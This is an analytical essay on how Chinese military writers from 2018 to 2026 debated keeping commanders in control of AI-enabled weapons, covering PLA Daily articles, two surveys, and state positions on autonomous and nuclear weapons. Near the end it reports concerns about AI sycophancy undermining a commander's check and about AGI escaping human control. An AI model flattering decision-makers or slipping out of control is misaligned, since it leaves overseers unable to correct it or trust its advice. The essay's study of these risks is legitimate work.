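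Other writers have looked to cooperation, including Araya and He (2024) in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. One reason for agreed limits, found in the Hoover Institution essay on AI rivalry, is that mistrust could feed an arms race and lead to "troubling compromises" on safety. The risk of accidents like those Scharre describes is a better reason. Neither government would want its machines to start a war by mistake, so both could benefit from a limit even if they trusted each other very little. In the example of the false radar track, a rule that no system may return fire beyond a certain area without an officer's order could keep the exchange local.

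Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026) describes a danger unrelated to speed. If an unmanned submersible were sent instead of a crewed ship to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, both sending it and sinking it might seem less confrontational, so both sides might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Jennifer Kavanagh, the think tank's director of military analysis, calls the appeal of having humans out of the loop "extremely high" and worries about the lack of transparency between opponents.

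That lack of transparency is also the main obstacle to agreed limits. Stokes points out that satellites reveal little about software for command and support. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove the requirement for an officer's approval overnight. Limits on visible behavior, such as how closely unmanned vessels may approach crewed ones, would be easier to check. Limits would also be more likely to last where each side already wanted to keep control for its own reasons, as China's leaders do with nuclear weapons. A navy could accept such limits and still automate the defense of its ships, so a government can act on parts of both conclusions.

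### The phrase in 2025 and 2026

*The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) still relies on Chen's article and quotes more of it than Scharre does. The additional lines describe war moving to a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which people mostly observe and occasionally intervene. If the translation is faithful, Chen wrote about the loop himself, and Kania was not just applying her own categories to his article.

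Bariiev, who works at the University of Warsaw, introduces the passage with the words "the Chinese MoD stated". It comes from an article that Chen, a writer at an army college, had published under his own name nine years earlier, and Bariiev's footnote cites both Chen and the college. Bariiev also credits Scharre with the term "Battlefield Singularity", although his next footnote cites Kania's report of that name. He says China is closer to the singularity than any other great power but gives no measurement, and he argues that rivalry makes it "effectively impossible" to slow down. Most of his theory comes from other sources, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, quantum physics and Plato.

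Similar wording does not necessarily mean a connection to Chen, and neither of the following works is evidence of what the PLA thinks. *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* (2018) uses "battle space singularity" for a cyber conflict in which one side has become too fast for the other to understand. The faster side stays in control and "owns" the singularity, whereas Chen expected human commanders in general to fall behind. Zweibelson uses "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense, for a merging of people and technology that would transform humanity.

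Recent writing on AI safety has turned to newer Chinese texts. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, which has a strong interest in AI risk, discusses Rong and Hu's 2025 article on artificial general intelligence. The post warns that overestimating China risks needless escalation and underestimating it risks being caught off guard. A partial English translation of the article took a year to appear and contained errors. An analyst writing for War on the Rocks searched the full text of Chinese articles for statements that a human commander makes the final decision.

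## What Chinese military writers said about human control, 2018 to 2026

Chen's premise that combat will outpace human thought came up repeatedly in PLA writing after 2018. Fewer writers accepted his conclusion that commanders would have to give up most individual decisions. PLA writers usually wanted a person to remain in charge but disagreed about what that person should still decide.

### Dividing up the decisions, 2018 and 2019

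*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, but its theory pages carry signed opinion, not orders. In 2018 its contributors wrote more about what future war would look like than about the human role in it. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a March article in which Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College thought intelligentized warfare was heading towards a fusion of human and machine intelligence, which would bring advantages in both decisions and actions. In July, Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the National Defense University compared the effect of AI with that of gunpowder and the steam engine, and neither their argument nor the March one requires people to stop making decisions.

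Li Minghai went further in a January 2019 *PLA Daily* article on how intelligentized wars are won. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel and deputy director of a center for war and crisis response at the National Defense University. His article describes three kinds of decision-making. In the first, people make the high-level decisions that call for some artistry, and machines process the data. In the second, a "cloud brain" connects scattered units and supports their command. In the third, which depends on further advances in neural networks, AI might become more self-aware and make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

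That is more radical than Chen's prediction, in which the commander keeps ultimate authority. Their reasons also differ. Li imagines machines becoming good enough to decide strategy, whereas Chen expects people to become too slow. Speed still matters to Li, who expects victory to come from earlier warning, "shortening the period of decision-making" and attacking first, according to passages quoted by The Washington Times (2019). Some of the article is plainly speculative, such as his suggestion that a swarm of robots might be more powerful than a nuclear explosion.

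A month later, Dong Jianmin came closer to Chen's reasoning in *China National Defense Daily*, a sister paper of *PLA Daily*. Dong argued that human brains and senses cannot take in so much rapidly changing information, and that decisions left to commanders alone would come too late to be useful. But he proposed software that gives commanders current analysis and prompts them to decide, with people and machines making the decisions together.

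The most careful answer came in April 2019 from Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science. In *PLA Daily*, they divided command into three levels:

| Level | Typical decisions | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets, permitting an attack | AI in air, missile and network defense; people in politically sensitive or complex cases |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, allocating resources | People, with some authority passing to AI |
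| Strategic | Starting and ending combat, using weapons that cause mass casualties | People, with AI only assisting |

Yuan and his co-authors wanted to avoid failures caused by slow human reactions, so they gave machines the most authority over decisions that must be made in seconds, where the tempo argument is strongest. They expected people to keep the final decision at the strategic level even if AI improved rapidly.

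For the exception to work, someone would have to judge in advance which cases are politically sensitive. A crew would have only a few seconds to act, so it might have to switch the system to manual control whenever civilian aircraft are near.

Twelve days later, *PLA Daily* published an article by Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces defending the human role. Wang described people as the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" and placed them at the center of the OODA loop. Iida found no consensus in this debate, although many writers firmly believed that humans should have the final say at high levels. The writers also had not agreed on a term for decisions that people and machines make together.

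### Speed as an advantage and a danger, 2020 and 2021

These writers do not divide neatly into two camps. In January 2020, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei wrote a *PLA Daily* article on what would not change in intelligentized warfare, which Iida lists among the arguments for the importance of people. A week later they wrote another on what would change, which predicted a "command brain" that would be integrated with the human brain.

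Slogans can also overstate how far a writer wants to remove people. In February 2020, a writer in PLA Daily (2020) contrasted informatized warfare, which has the human in the loop, with intelligentized warfare, which has "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). The writer went on to discuss reconnaissance work such as cleaning data, searching for signals and recognizing patterns, in which people would assist the machines. An army could automate all of this and still require an officer to approve every strike.

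In May, another contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that faster decisions might greatly weaken or eliminate human supervision at every level from tactics to strategy. On a fully automated battlefield, the contributor wrote, AI would lock onto targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began. The other side would have less time to respond, and so more reason to strike first.

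The same writer also wrote that no great power dares to fall behind, so countries may deploy systems they do not trust. The writer accepted much of the tempo argument but regarded the loss of human control as a risk to guard against.

A May 2021 article in PLA Daily (2021) tried to show how far the OODA loop had already shrunk:

| War | Approximate length of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 3 days |
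| Kosovo, 1999 | 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time |

The writer concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The figures probably do not all measure the same thing, since planning an air campaign differs greatly from attacking a target that a drone has just found. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence that humans must be removed from the decision loop, because American officers kept approving strikes as the cycle became 432 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, and the armed drones that Azerbaijan flew over Nagorno-Karabakh had human operators.

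### Two surveys of Chinese writing

In a 2021 study, Pollpeter and Kerrigan of CNA, an American defense research organization, examined 52 articles by Chinese writers, published from October 2017 to December 2020. Most of the writers described humans as remaining in command. A minority expected machines to replace people because people would be too slow.

The study therefore gives some support to Kania's later remark that views like Chen's recurred in other Chinese writing, but it does not suggest that they were typical. Its sample is also small compared with the thousands of Chinese articles on the subject. The word "singularity" does not appear in the study. Some of the 52 writers may have used 奇点 without Pollpeter and Kerrigan mentioning it, but the two analysts evidently did not need the term to describe the debate.

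Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all, for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Of these, 132 (36%) discussed intelligentization. Forty dealt with military decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing people's thinking and 10 with battlefield awareness.

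Many writers expected AI to speed up commanders' decisions. Some predicted that its role would grow in three phases. A language model would first answer commanders' questions about past wars, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning to combat. Their main argument for the third phase was that AI had outscored most human candidates in law and biology examinations, so it might also surpass most commanders.

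One argument reverses Chen's concern about speed. It is that the battlefield has so many interacting parts that a machine would need enormous computing power, perhaps a quantum computer, to learn fast enough to keep up. Without that power, the AI would be too slow as well.

The closest match to Chen in Takagi's survey is a warning that military operations could outpace political leaders and cause a war to escalate unintentionally. Chen, however, was writing about the commanders who fight the war. Takagi also mentions a "technological singularity" in the futurists' sense. According to the article he cites, AI can approach human intelligence but cannot surpass it until the singularity arrives, so humans will remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield until then.

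Takagi's sample is a good guide to what one important newspaper printed in one year. He grouped the articles by subject but did not count how many favored removing people from decisions, so his figures cannot show whether the minority that Pollpeter and Kerrigan found had grown or shrunk. He also mistakenly writes that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote the passage in which it did.

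### The cautious writers

Some Chinese writers objected to exaggerated claims about AI. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) rejects both contempt for the technology and the belief that it can do everything. Zhang Long's article appeared in *People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's newspaper, as part of a series teaching naval personnel about intelligent warfare. The US Naval War College published a translation.

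Zhang thinks AI cannot change the nature of war. In his view, war will still serve politics, and soldiers and ordinary people will still decide its outcome. But he expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model." Another article in the series went further and, as the Naval War College describes it, praised intelligent unmanned systems for eliminating the need for command and control.

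A *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 was much clearer about the commander's role. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that it called for AI to enhance rather than replace human agency. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?*, the article said machines should analyze data and suggest actions, while commanders make the final decisions. It argued that a machine cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them, and that people may be unable to see how it reached its answer.

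These are good reasons for keeping a commander, but they do not answer Chen's argument, because a person can be more creative and more accountable than a machine and still be too slow. The writer also favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", which leaves open whether a person would approve each shot. On missile defense, where time is shortest, the writer said that even advanced autonomous systems typically rely on human operators for final decisions. Yuan and his co-authors had recommended letting machines make those decisions.

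Three weeks later, *PLA Daily* published the article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is roughly as capable as a human across all kinds of tasks. Both worked at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, and Hu had led the design of the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system.

Rong and Hu accept that AGI would react far faster than people, but they describe a dilemma over whether to let it fire weapons. They suggest that AGI will be much less effective as a deterrent if humans keep that authority, but machines will decide who lives and dies if humans hand it over. Chen's commander loses time by insisting on approval. In Rong and Hu's account, a country that insists on it may also lose some of its ability to deter an enemy.

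They conclude that the technology must remain under human control and follow human values. They are less sure that this is possible, and cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said he knows of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. The danger they describe is greater than the one Chen describes, because a machine that people cannot control would be a problem even on a slow battlefield.

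Rong and Hu make this argument without using the word "singularity" (奇点). Other PLA writers may still have used it again in 2025 and 2026. At the 2023 rate, *PLA Daily* alone would have published about 700 theory articles in those two years. Chinese writers could also have used the word in its physical or futurist sense.

By 2026, the debate had extended to the quality of the advice that commanders receive. The South China Morning Post reported a *PLA Daily* warning about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. This tendency makes human control over the final decision a weaker safeguard. If a commander already believes that a radar track is hostile and sycophantic software confirms his belief, his approval adds no independent check, however much time he has to decide.

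Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that *PLA Daily* writers repeatedly assure readers that machines may sort data, draft options and shorten the decision cycle, but that authority and responsibility belong to the commander. Lim doubts that the PLA can still keep this promise. The repetition shows which position the newspaper's editors were comfortable printing, but not how a unit would behave under attack.

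### What the Chinese state has said

None of these writers was setting policy, and CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* warns that such writings are not authoritative. China's diplomats and leaders have made more formal commitments, but these are narrower than the assurances in the newspapers.

In a 2018 position paper for UN talks in Geneva, China gave five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal. No human intervenes or has control at any point during its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and injures regardless of conditions or targets. It learns from its surroundings, so its abilities may grow beyond what people expected.

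A weapon needs all five characteristics to meet this definition. A swarm that found and killed its own targets would not meet it if an officer could switch it off, or if its software did not learn during the mission. Few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so China could support a ban on such weapons and give up very little. In a 2022 working paper, China called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable" but accepted highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The arrangement Chen predicted, with a person on the loop, could meet that condition.

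China's leaders have been more specific about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Yuan and his co-authors took the same position on weapons that cause mass casualties. Xi and Biden's statement carries more authority than any article, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not limit the use of AI in the systems that would warn a leader of an attack. Neither government offered a way to check compliance.

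On 21 November 2026, governments at the UN talks agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so China could have blocked the decision, but the fact that it did not is only weak evidence of what it wants the rules to say. If the final text used China's 2018 definition, it would exclude nearly all the weapons PLA writers discussed.

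### What is known about systems in service

The PLA wants more AI in its forces. RAND (2026) describes intelligentization as a top priority for Xi, and the PLA has said that it uses AI on several kinds of weapon platform, including unmanned ones. Neither statement shows how much autonomy those weapons have.

Displays of new equipment are not much more helpful. Defense One (2025) describes an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" that combines armored vehicles, drone swarms, loitering munitions, electronic warfare and a digital command system said to give a real-time picture of the battlefield. Chinese analysts claimed that such brigades were more digitized than American ones. But equipment on display may not have reached ordinary units, and a brigade can be highly digitized while its officers still approve every attack.

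An article in PLA Daily (April 2023) was more candid, describing the unmanned platforms of the time as relatively weak, not very intelligent and limited in autonomy. It said they were poorly suited to a fast, fiercely contested battlefield, and that differences in technical standards made it hard for them to fight alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. A PLA newspaper has little reason to invent such shortcomings, so the article is better evidence than a display. It also agrees with Stokes's 2024 testimony. But AI has improved a great deal since then, and neither source can show what the PLA had in service by December 2026.

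The 2023 writer wanted unmanned platforms to keep formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from a crewed platform without constant control. A pilot might order an attack and let the drone work out its route. The drone would have more autonomy in flight, but a person would still choose the target.

There is no reliable public information on whether an officer has to approve each shot by a PLA weapon that uses AI, how long the officer has to decide, what the weapon does if it loses contact, or whether a unit could turn off the approval requirement in wartime. These settings would determine whether a person was in, on or out of the loop, and the same drone could operate in any of these ways.
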